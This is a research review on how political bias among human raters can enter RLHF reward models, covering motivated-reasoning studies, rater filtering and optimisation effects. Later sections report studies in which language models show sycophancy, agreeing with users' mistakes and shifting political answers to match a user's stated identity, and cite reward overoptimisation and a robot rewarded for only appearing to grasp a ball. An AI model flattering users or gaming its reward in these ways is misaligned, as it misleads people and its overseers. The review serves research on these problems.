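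This makes "identity protection" a slightly odd name for what happened, because participants had little reason to protect an identity that a quiz had given them minutes earlier. A simpler description is that people like to hear good things about their own group and accept them more easily. Some participants may also have treated the task as a game and given answers that favored their team without believing them. Paying participants for correct answers would show whether the gap shrinks. Participants who had just been told that they belonged with Spain may also have remembered Spanish achievements more easily, which could make flattering claims feel true even to people who had no wish to believe them.

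On questions with well-known answers, real partisans may show a smaller bias than members of Team Spain did, even though a lifelong Democrat probably cares more about the party than about Team Spain. Most Americans know little about how Spain compares with Greece, so they have few facts to stop them from leaning towards their team. On Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons for it, and a partisan who knows the crime figures has less freedom to do so than a member of Team Spain who is guessing about Nobel Prizes.

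The experiment also can't show how much of real partisans' bias comes from loyalty and how much from differences in knowledge. Hubeny and colleagues removed those differences to test whether loyalty alone could produce bias. In ordinary politics, loyalty and knowledge reinforce each other over many years, because loyal Democrats and Republicans choose different news and friends, and then learn different things from them.

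### Holding beliefs fixed on real political questions

Thaler's experiment on trust in news, which Little and Nunnari describe, kept people's real politics and controlled for their prior beliefs differently, by building each message around the participant's own middle estimate. People still trusted welcome messages more. Thaler's and Hubeny's results support each other because the experiments have different weaknesses. Thaler's used real loyalties and topics, so its result can't be peculiar to made-up teams.

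Thaler's method does depend on people choosing their figure well. Suppose a participant names a figure but, on reflection, would put the chance that the truth is above it at 55%. Suppose also that, as far as the participant knows, the source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. After a message of "above", the probability that the source is reliable should be

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50) ≈ 52%

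and after a message of "below" it should be

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%

An honest participant would then trust one message 5 percentage points more than the other. If such slips are random, they cancel out across many people. They would look like motivated reasoning only if people tended to misstate their beliefs in a particular direction, for example to sound moderate.

### How much prior beliefs explain

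On a familiar political issue, much of what looks like party loyalty may be ordinary disagreement about the facts. Bago and colleagues studied this using arguments for and against human-caused climate change from a website that collects real arguments on public controversies. They asked Americans about their party and, separately, their beliefs about climate change. Party and belief were only moderately correlated, at 0.34 in one study and 0.44 in the other, and most Republicans in both studies believed that humans were causing climate change. The researchers could therefore compare people in the same party who held different beliefs about climate change.

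Bago and colleagues also controlled how much people could think. Some participants had 28 seconds to respond to each argument while remembering a pattern of dots. Others had no time limit. If people use careful reasoning mainly to defend their party, Democrats and Republicans should disagree more when they have time to reason.

Once the researchers accounted for beliefs, extra thought moved people towards what they already believed about the climate, rather than towards their party's usual position. When participants who doubted human-caused climate change had time to think, they agreed more with the arguments against it, by about 13 points in the first study and 10 in the second. Believers who had time to think agreed with those arguments about 8 points less in each study. Republican believers also agreed about 6 points less, even though the arguments suited their party's usual position.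 Time to think made no clear difference to how people judged the arguments *for* human-caused climate change, perhaps because they had heard them before.

Republicans were still less favourable than Democrats to the arguments for climate change after the researchers adjusted for beliefs. The evidence was clear in the first study (p = 0.007) and borderline in the second (p = 0.051). In the second study, the researchers measured beliefs with two questions instead of one, and asked them before people saw the arguments. The remaining difference could reflect party loyalty or beliefs that one or two questions didn't capture.

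Bago and colleagues think their participants were mostly trying to be accurate, because people also rely on prior beliefs when they reason about nonpolitical subjects. They acknowledge that people defending a favourite belief would produce the same results. Party loyalty may also have shaped those prior beliefs years earlier, for instance through people's choice of news.

These findings are compatible with those of Hubeny and colleagues. People can favour their group when they know of nothing else that divides them, and can also rely heavily on their beliefs when they have relevant ones. But the climate study gives reason not to attribute every gap between Democratic and Republican raters to identity-protective reasoning. Some of those raters will be mistaken about the climate because they believed something false they were told, as happens on any subject.

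### How large is the bias on factual items?

A reasonable estimate is that people are about 10 percentage points more likely to answer a factual question correctly when the answer suits their politics. For example, they might get 75% of such questions right, and 65% of equally difficult questions whose answers suit the other side. The invented judge who got 80% and 60% right would have a 20-point gap, twice the typical size.

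The estimate depends mostly on Stagnaro and colleagues' probability sample of Americans, who read tables correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the result suited their politics. The gap in the meta-analysis is larger, equivalent to about 14 points in favourable judgments for its unpublished studies and about 25 for its full set, but these figures include opinions about policies and politicians, which have no correct answer to limit bias. Some judgments show less bias. Reins and Wiegmann's *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies* reports two experiments with 1,040 people, in which sharing a politician's party only weakly affected whether partisans called a deceptive statement a lie.

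A bias of 5 to 15 points seems plausible for most factual tasks. It could be close to zero when the answer is obvious, and well above 15 points when the evidence is as ambiguous as the protest video. Identity-protective reasoning probably accounts for only part of the gap, since some of it comes from what people honestly believed beforehand. Nobody has yet measured how much identity-protective reasoning contributes among real partisans.

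A review of misinformation research in the US National Science Foundation's public repository concludes that people are much more likely to reject true information that conflicts with their beliefs than to accept false information that agrees with them. If raters do the same, their most common partisan mistake will be to mark down an accurate answer because they don't want it to be true.

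## Are skilled and expert judges less biased, or more?

Hiring cleverer or professionally trained raters could reduce partisan bias or increase it. Such raters would probably make fewer mistakes in general, so they might make fewer partisan mistakes too. But the motivated numeracy hypothesis holds that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to defend their group's position, so the most skilled people on each side disagree the most. If so, a developer who screened raters with a maths test would get a more divided pool.

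### A table that is easy to misread

The hypothesis became famous through an experiment from 2013. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed people invented results from cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
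| No ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages, and had to say whether crime was more likely to fall or to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one.

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (74.8%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (83.6%), so the table favours the ban. Two shortcuts make the ban look harmful instead. One is to look only at the cities with a ban, where crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. The other is to compare the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose to the 107 without one, ignoring that the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban.

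The researchers reversed the correct answer by swapping the two column headings. The numbers and the difficulty of the arithmetic stayed the same, but the table now showed that the ban was associated with more crime. They also used the same numbers for a trial of a skin cream, which has no political meaning.

### The original result

The participants were 1,111 American adults recruited through the polling firm YouGov. Each saw one of four versions: the cream or the ban, with a good or a bad result. They also took a nine-question numeracy test and scored 3.7 on average. 59% misread their table, which is worse than guessing, because the shortcuts lead people to the wrong answer.

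With the skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75% of people who scored seven or more on the test read the table correctly. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was congenial. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who scored seven with people who scored three. The higher scorers' estimated advantage, in percentage points, was:

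| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

The two figures on the right are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The partisan gap was 25 points among people with low scores and 45 points among people with high scores.

Kahan and colleagues explained this by proposing that people think harder when the easy answer is unwelcome. Suppose a numerate Democrat sees the table above. The shortcut suggests that the ban increased crime, which is unwelcome, so the Democrat checks by working out the proportions and finds the right answer. A numerate Republican likes the shortcut's answer and stops there. A less numerate Democrat may also want to check, but can't do the calculation.

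If this is right, numerate raters would still make fewer mistakes than other raters, but their mistakes would be more one-sided. Suppose two raters each read 100 congenial and 100 uncongenial tables. The less numerate rater gets 50 and 25 right, and the more numerate rater 75 and 30, which gives the gaps of 25 and 45 points. The first rater makes 125 mistakes, of which 75 favour the rater's own side and 50 favour the other. The second makes only 95, but 70 favour the rater's own side and 25 favour the other. A developer who wants the fewest mistakes should hire the second rater, though one who fears a consistent political lean might prefer the first.

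The original evidence for this pattern was fairly thin. The partisan gap was 20 points larger among numerate participants, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true increase could have been as small as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more on the numeracy test, so fewer than 30 of these high scorers saw each version of the table, even before they were divided by politics. Prior beliefs also clearly affected the answers. Participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising after a ban. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

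### Attempts to repeat it

Researchers use "motivated numeracy" for two findings, which makes the replications hard to count. One is that people read tables more accurately when the result suits them. The other, which made the original experiment surprising, is that this bias grows with numeracy. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but it found the bias and not its growth with numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failed replication. By their count in 2023, one independent team had replicated the growth, six had failed to and three had mixed results. Nurse and Grant, the team that succeeded, tested 504 people in Australia on climate change. Kahan and Peters, two of the original researchers, had also repeated their own result with 1,596 people.

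Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, mostly British, and replaced the gun ban with a stricter entry policy for immigrants at risk of radicalisation. People's outlooks affected how they read the table (p = 0.03 and 0.04 on two measures of outlook), but the effect was no stronger among the numerate (p = 0.72 and 0.87). This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it couldn't distinguish numerate people from highly numerate ones. All the participants had just spent ten minutes researching the topic online, which may have changed how they approached the table.

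Persson and colleagues (2021) preregistered a larger replication with 3,000 people. They found no general tendency for political differences to grow with numeracy, as Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*.

Yu and Opfer's own study of 1,000 Americans also found no such tendency when they sorted people by politics. But when they sorted people by what each person had expected the table to show, numeracy helped more with tables that confirmed the expectation. The same was true of the skin cream table, which had nothing to do with politics. Perhaps numerate people check a result more carefully when it surprises them, whatever the subject. However, this analysis was unplanned, and some participants may not have been paying much attention. About 57% of those asked thought a new skin cream would tend to make rashes worse, and politics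 was only weakly related to opinions on gun control.

Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no partisan gap. In October 2020 they gave 1,500 Americans a table about a skin cream and one about a pandemic topic such as lockdowns, masks, vaccines or the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the tables about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported, regardless of their numeracy.

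People's prior beliefs strongly affected their answers. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When it showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% read it correctly. When the researchers swapped the headings, 91% read it incorrectly. Most people seem to have reported what they had heard about the disease. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake, though a developer who saw only the ratings might suspect partisan loyalty.

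The lack of a partisan gap is less informative for vaccines than for masks and lockdowns. The researchers assumed that a table showing harm from a vaccine would suit Democrats, because leading Democrats were then wary of a vaccine approved under President Trump, but participants may not have seen it that way. Masks and lockdowns had clearer political meanings by then, and there was no gap on those either.

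### A representative sample

Kahan and Peters replied that a proper test needs a large, representative sample of Americans, and that the failed replications had used small groups of people who were easy to recruit. This objection is reasonable, because showing that a gap grows with skill takes many more people than showing that a gap exists, and the numerate conservatives who sign up for paid online studies may differ from other numerate conservatives.

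Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by sampling from the whole US population rather than relying on volunteers. Before starting, they checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. They preregistered the study, kept the original study's numbers, and assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants gave their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read one table.

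Besides the 9.3-point advantage for congenial results, the researchers found that more numerate people read the table more accurately. Unlike in the original study, numeracy helped about equally on both kinds of table, with the same increase worth 11.1 points on congenial tables and 11.0 points on uncongenial ones. The estimated interaction, which measures how much more numeracy helps with congenial tables, was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points (P = 0.94), whereas it would have to be large for Kahan and colleagues' explanation to hold.

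None of the five topics clearly showed the original pattern, though taxation came closest (P = 0.069). On gun control, the original topic, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with a partisan gap of about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among people above it. Only about a fifth of the sample saw that topic, and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.089), so this result does not show that numeracy reduces bias about guns. But it is hard to reconcile with a gap that nearly doubles among more numerate people.

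The study also tested whether numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs, as Yu and Opfer's results suggest. People were about 6 points more likely to read a table correctly when it agreed with what they already believed, and this advantage didn't grow with numeracy either (P = 0.80). The partisan gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs.

So the bias replicated, but the finding that it grows with skill did not. A numeracy test is still worth using for tasks that involve reading data, because numerate raters will get more answers right on both sides. But selecting for numeracy won't make raters less partisan, so a developer who hires numerate raters from one party can expect roughly the same partisan gap, with higher accuracy overall.

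### Reflective people and news headlines

Besides numeracy, psychologists measure cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. A typical question is "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" Many people say first, but the answer is second. In Kahan's earlier work, people who did well on such questions were more politically divided in how they judged evidence, which suggested that motivated numeracy was part of a wider pattern.

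A recent British study, *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), provides weak evidence to the contrary. Its 504 participants gave 4,963 ratings of news messages, and they favoured messages that suited them on both political and nonpolitical topics. Cognitive reflection had at most a small relationship with this bias, and if anything, more reflective people were less biased on political topics. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

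The best evidence for the hypothesis now comes from a much larger dataset. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. People with higher cognitive reflection scores were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they called more headlines false overall. But a headline's political slant affected their threshold for accepting it as true slightly more than it affected other people's. On the paper's scale, the average effect of a congenial slant on the threshold was 0.29, and the extra effect associated with reflection was 0.16 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.24).

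Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the extra effect is modest, and they point out that large, representative studies had failed to find it. The difference between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Stagnaro's table contains everything needed to read it correctly, so a numerate person can calculate the answer. A headline usually can't be checked by reasoning alone, so a reflective person has to judge whether it sounds plausible. That judgment depends on what they have read before, which differs between Democrats and Republicans. If reflective people use such background knowledge more, their thresholds could differ more by party even if they have no wish to protect a group.

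A reflective rater can also be more biased than another rater and still be the better choice. Consider two invented raters:

| | Truth sensitivity (d') | Threshold shift | Congenial true claims accepted | Uncongenial true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reflective | 1.0 | 0.15 | 74% | 64% |
| More reflective | 1.6 | 0.23 | 85% | 72% |

The shift lowers each rater's threshold for accepting claims that suit their own side and raises it by the same amount for claims that suit the other side. The reflective rater has the wider partisan gap, about 13 points compared with 11, but also accepts more of the true claims that suit the other side. If the developer had judged the raters by the gap alone, it would have rejected the more accurate one.

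### Judges and lawyers

Professional expertise might affect bias differently from general ability, because professionals learn what to look at and what to ignore. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* with 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

Participants had to decide how an ambiguous law applied to a set of facts. In one problem, they decided whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others read that it was for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. Who the water is for doesn't affect whether the containers are litter, so a fair reader should give the same answer in both versions. A second problem used the conflict over abortion in a similar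 way.

Members of the public gave different answers depending on whether the facts suited their cultural outlook. Law students were only modestly less biased. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not show this bias.

When the researchers asked about risks such as those of climate change and legalising marijuana, the judges were divided along the same cultural lines as the public. They seem to have set their cultural outlook aside only when doing legal work. The title's "situation sense" is an old term for a trained lawyer's ability to recognise which features of a case matter.

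The students' results suggest that reasoning skill and an interest in law aren't enough to produce this ability, since law students have both. Years of practice are a more likely explanation, but the judges and lawyers were also older, and lawyers who can't put their politics aside may leave the profession or never become judges.

These results don't show that judges are unbiased in court. The judges answered hypothetical problems about the wording of ordinary laws, and a sample of 253 could be too small to detect a slight bias. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, note that earlier research found ideological voting on the US Supreme Court, which takes many cases where the law leaves more room for disagreement.

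Saks and Borgida's own experiment shows that being told about a legal rule can help very little. They asked 270 ordinary Americans whether they would have upheld precedent (the court's own past decisions) in two real cases: *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, and *Loper*, a less famous case about whether federal agencies or courts should interpret unclear laws. Liberals and conservatives said they valued precedent about equally. Yet in *Dobbs*, people's views on abortion predicted their choice, while their views on precedent did not. The odds that someone who identified as pro-life would uphold precedent were about 0.15 times the odds for someone pro-choice. In *Loper*, where fewer people had a side, those who valued precedent more were more likely to uphold it, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

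Before deciding, some participants read statements by Supreme Court justices about why precedent matters, but this made no clear difference to their choices in either case. Whether to overturn *Roe v. Wade* is partly a question of value, so none of these people made a factual error. But the result is discouraging for developers who hope to remove bias by adding a paragraph on impartiality to the rating guidelines. The judges in the other experiment, by contrast, had spent years applying rules to cases they might have preferred to decide differently.

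### Immigration researchers

Researchers also have years of training that is supposed to protect them from believing what they want. In a project led by the sociologist Nate Breznau, dozens of research teams received the same international survey data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy before they began. Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 of these teams.

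The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of immigration's effect on support for welfare programmes ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find a positive effect, and teams that opposed it tended to find a negative one. The difference arose mainly from how they set up their analyses. A team has to decide, for example, which countries and years to include, and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by recent arrivals. Each choice can be defensible, but together they can change the result.

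The participants also scored one another's research designs. Teams with strong views in either direction received lower scores than teams with moderate views. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that the committed teams knew more about the subject and chose better methods.

An earlier analysis of the same project reached a much less worrying conclusion. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) reported that researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results. More than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained, even after Breznau and colleagues coded each team's decisions.

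Both findings can be true. Teams with opposite politics can differ on average even if most of the variation between individual teams has nothing to do with politics, just as men are taller than women on average though height varies widely within each sex. But the earlier analysis should lower our confidence in the later one. A few unusual teams could strongly affect the result, because so much of the variation is unexplained and few researchers wanted tougher immigration laws. The researchers also chose their own politics, so the study can't show that politics caused the difference. Teams on opposite sides may have learned different methods or honestly expected different results.

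### Which kinds of expertise protect

The judges and the immigration researchers were both highly trained, but the researchers had more discretion. A judge reading the littering problem had one decision to make, a text to apply and long practice in ignoring who benefits. A research team had to make many decisions, often with no agreed rule, and could see how each one changed the result. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning needs reasons that seem to justify the preferred conclusion. Expertise in a subject supplies more of these reasons, but a strict rule excludes some of them.

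Education and political knowledge seem to offer little protection against bias by themselves. Stolp and colleagues found in Germany that ideological bias was distinct from both, and Sultan and colleagues found that people with more formal education were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The review *From political to democratic sophistication* concludes from earlier research that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning. That may be too strong, because the similar claim about numeracy has replicated badly. Still, a degree in political science is a poor reason to assume that a rater will be fair to both parties. Stolp and colleagues also found that people who were biased on climate and energy tended to be biased on migration and crime, so a developer could learn more by testing raters for bias than by looking at their qualifications.

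Help with the task can raise accuracy without necessarily reducing partisanship. Yu and Opfer drew the table's figures as two bars of equal length, each divided into the share of cities where crime rose and the share where it fell, which makes the right comparison easy to see. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, with about the same gain for the skin cream and the gun ban. People who saw the bars first also did somewhat better on the ordinary table afterwards, with 50% correct instead of 43%, but they had already seen the same numbers once.

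The judges' experience would be most relevant to raters who apply a narrow written standard, such as whether an answer correctly reports what a cited study found. A rater could practise on many cases with known answers, including plenty that the rater finds politically unwelcome. This is an extrapolation from courtrooms, and the law students' results suggest that a short course would not be enough. An immigration economist judging whether a chatbot's summary of the immigration literature is balanced is more like Breznau's researchers. The economist will catch errors that other raters miss, but must also decide which studies deserve the most weight, and the economist's politics could easily influence that decision.

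## How would raters' bias pass into a trained model?

Because a reward model contains no record of raters' politics, their bias can enter it only by changing how often they choose each kind of answer. A small addition to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how large that change could be, and later training steps can then make it larger or smaller.

### Adding group loyalty to the formula

Suppose a rater's choice depends both on quality and on which side an answer helps:

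P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q + b × g)

Here q is the true quality gap between the two answers, and b is the strength of the bias. The last term, g, is +1 if A suits the rater's side and −1 if it doesn't. If b is zero, this is the ordinary formula.

In the rifle-ban example, A is the accurate answer, and it suits opponents of the ban. Let q be 1, so that an unbiased rater would choose A 73% of the time, and let b be 1.5. Opponents then choose A with probability sigmoid(2.5), or 92%, and supporters with probability sigmoid(−0.5), or 38%.

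The developer usually doesn't know who is on which side, and fits one gap to everybody's choices. If a share p of the pool chooses A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Raters in the pool | Share choosing A | Fitted gap | Fitted gap if b is only 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half opponents, half supporters | 65% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 80% supporters of the ban | 49% | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| 80% opponents of the ban | 81% | 1.48 | 1.14 |

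If the raters are evenly split on the ban, the accurate answer still wins, but by 0.62 instead of 1. If 80% support the ban, the gap falls to −0.05, so training slightly favours the answer that misreports the study. If 80% oppose it, the accurate answer wins by 1.48, more than the 1 it would win by without bias. The example is invented, and it assumes that both sides are equally biased.

Opposite biases in the balanced pool would cancel out if the two answers were equally good, but they don't when A is better. Most raters would then choose A even without bias, so bias raises the share of the ban's opponents who choose A (from 73% to 92%) by less than it lowers the share of supporters who do (from 73% to 38%).

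The order can flip only if b is larger than q, because otherwise even the raters whom A doesn't suit choose it more than half the time. A b of 1.5 is very large. It puts 55 percentage points between the two groups, while a reasonable estimate for factual questions is about 10. A 10-point difference corresponds to a b of about 0.25, the value used in the last column of the table. At that strength, a lopsided pool of raters changes the size of the gap, but the better answer still wins unless the two are close in quality. That estimate comes from people reading tables, though, and raters comparing two fluent paragraphs may have more room for bias. Only data from actual ratings can show how far raters differ by party.

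*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that fitting this kind of formula to raters who differ in unrecorded ways ranks answers by Borda count, meaning how often raters would choose each answer over the alternatives. This ranking doesn't preserve the strength of each rater's preference. In the pool with 80% supporters, the average of the raters' gaps is still slightly positive, at 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.1, but fewer than half of them choose A, so A loses.

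Collecting more ratings from the same pool doesn't remove a bias the raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through similar algebra for a different source of bias, stress that shifts raters' judgment. Random errors average out as ratings accumulate, but a shift in one direction stays the same size. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured such a shift in real ratings.

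### When quality control removes one side

Developers usually try to remove ratings from people who click carelessly or misread the task, and they often treat disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. On a political question, however, the people who disagree may simply belong to the smaller political group. *ARTICLE* (2024) warns that when one group dominates the pool of raters, such filters remove whatever perspective the other group could add.

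*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in a large public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, because such disagreement probably meant that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something.

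Suppose five raters split by party, with four giving a 2 and one giving a −2. The filter removes the dissenting rating and keeps the pair. If there are only three raters and they split two to one, it drops the pair. In a pool where 20% of people belong to the smaller side and everybody rates strictly by party, the smaller side would supply only about 6% of the surviving ratings on pairs with five raters. Real ratings won't divide so neatly, but the finished dataset will still show less disagreement than there was among the raters.

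Other filters score each rater across many items. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on ratings of harmful language by 123 people and on a survey of 207 online workers. Earlier researchers had identified the spammers in both datasets. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed. Most spammers looked much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering at random. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label drifted away from the honest raters' average.

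Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and varied how many of 500 items the groups disagreed on. Standard methods for estimating the correct label kept recovering the majority's opinion, but they got the minority's wrong more often as the number of divisive items grew.

A developer can also select raters for agreement with its own staff. According to Coyne, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when it hired raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Anthropic did not filter on agreement in its 2022 project. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a team that accepted a batch of ratings only if the team agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it. The team did not aim for 100%, partly to avoid introducing its own biases. Even in one project that selected raters for agreement with researchers,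 the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

These filters probably do little political harm in a general dataset. Someone who rates thousands of answers about coding and cooking won't stand out for being partisan on a handful about guns. The risk is greater if the whole project is about politics, or if the filter works pair by pair, as NVIDIA's did. No filter based on agreement can catch a bias that most of the raters share, because they agree with one another.

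### What optimisation does with a slanted reward

In the ideal case, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show, optimising against a reward model that gives one answer an extra Δr over another multiplies its odds by

exp(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two equally good answers. If bias leads raters to choose one of them 53% of the time instead of 50%, its reward is about 0.12 higher than the other's. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, its odds become about 3.3 to 1, so the trained model writes it 77% of the time, although raters chose it only 53% of the time.

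The same multiplication applies to differences in quality, so a full-point advantage for the other answer would easily outweigh the 0.12. Optimisation should therefore magnify a slant most visibly when the answers are otherwise close, such as two accurate summaries that differ in emphasis. Real training also stops short of the ideal case, so the 77% does not predict how a real model would behave.

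In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether models follow the reward in this way. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

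The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. The experiment used general factual questions, not partisan ones, but the same mathematics applies to any trait the reward model overvalues.

Raters' mistakes need not have any motive, political or otherwise. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

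Longer training can make such errors worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The language model's score on the reward it was trained on kept rising after its score from the large model had begun to fall. If a reward model slightly overvalues phrases that one party's raters like, further training could likewise fill the answers with those phrases, well past the point where the raters would find them convincing.

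### Answers that change with the user's politics

Even a balanced pool could train a model to tell each side what it likes. Raters read the user's prompt as well as the answers, and prompts often reveal the user's politics. Suppose conservatives rate the conservative-sounding prompts and liberals rate the liberal-sounding ones. With q at 1 and b at 1.5, the accurate answer beats its rival by 2.5 when it suits the user and loses by 0.5 when it doesn't. The average is 1, the same as it would be with unbiased raters. An auditor who checked only the model's average slant would find nothing wrong, although the reward favours misleading users on both sides.

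A prompt can reflect its rater's own beliefs because some developers have the same person write the prompt and rate the answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, notes that Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators to begin by writing a prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes models more sycophantic because raters will tend to reward answers that match their own beliefs, but they have not tested this. Raters might also prefer agreeable answers because such answers seem kinder to the user.

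Recent models change their answers to suit the user's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to questions from three political questionnaires, varying only the asker's stated identity. One of these contained 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of these questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28–62 points depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%.

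Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the shift is lopsided because models already treat an unidentified asker as wanting a Democratic answer. When they asked the models which option this asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. But models could also read a request that begins "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't be the whole explanation, but accept that it almost certainly contributes.

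*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a less ambiguous cue. The study tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with a set of prompts called POLI-SHIFT. One part placed a description of the user before an ordinary survey question. Among the eight models that gave enough usable answers to be included in this part, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while the user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

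In another part of the study, the only cue was wording, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models.

Neither study shows that rater feedback is the cause. Törnberg and Schimmel call it plausible, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their study doesn't identify the training mechanism. A model could also learn to match its audience from ordinary text, because people who write "illegal immigrants" are often addressing others who use the phrase. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training. Shapira and colleagues made one such comparison and found more sycophancy after reinforcement learning, but they tested it with factual questions. The questions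 in the two political studies were mainly about opinions, so those studies don't show that models tell liberals and conservatives different facts.

### What limits the damage

Political items may be a small share of the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. About 2.3% of the documents in its preference dataset leaned left or right, compared with an average of 5.4% across the four pre-training datasets they studied. Olmo 3's lean on policy issues was already present before it was trained on any preference data, so those data can't have created the lean, though they may have strengthened it.

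Political ratings are just as biased when they make up a small share of the data. Olmo 3's 2.3% is still more than 5,000 documents, and they are probably the ones most like the political questions that users ask. The other 98% can help by teaching the model general habits, such as reporting a source correctly, that may carry over to politics. The 2.3% also leaves out political documents that take no side, and a partisan rater could misjudge answers to those too.

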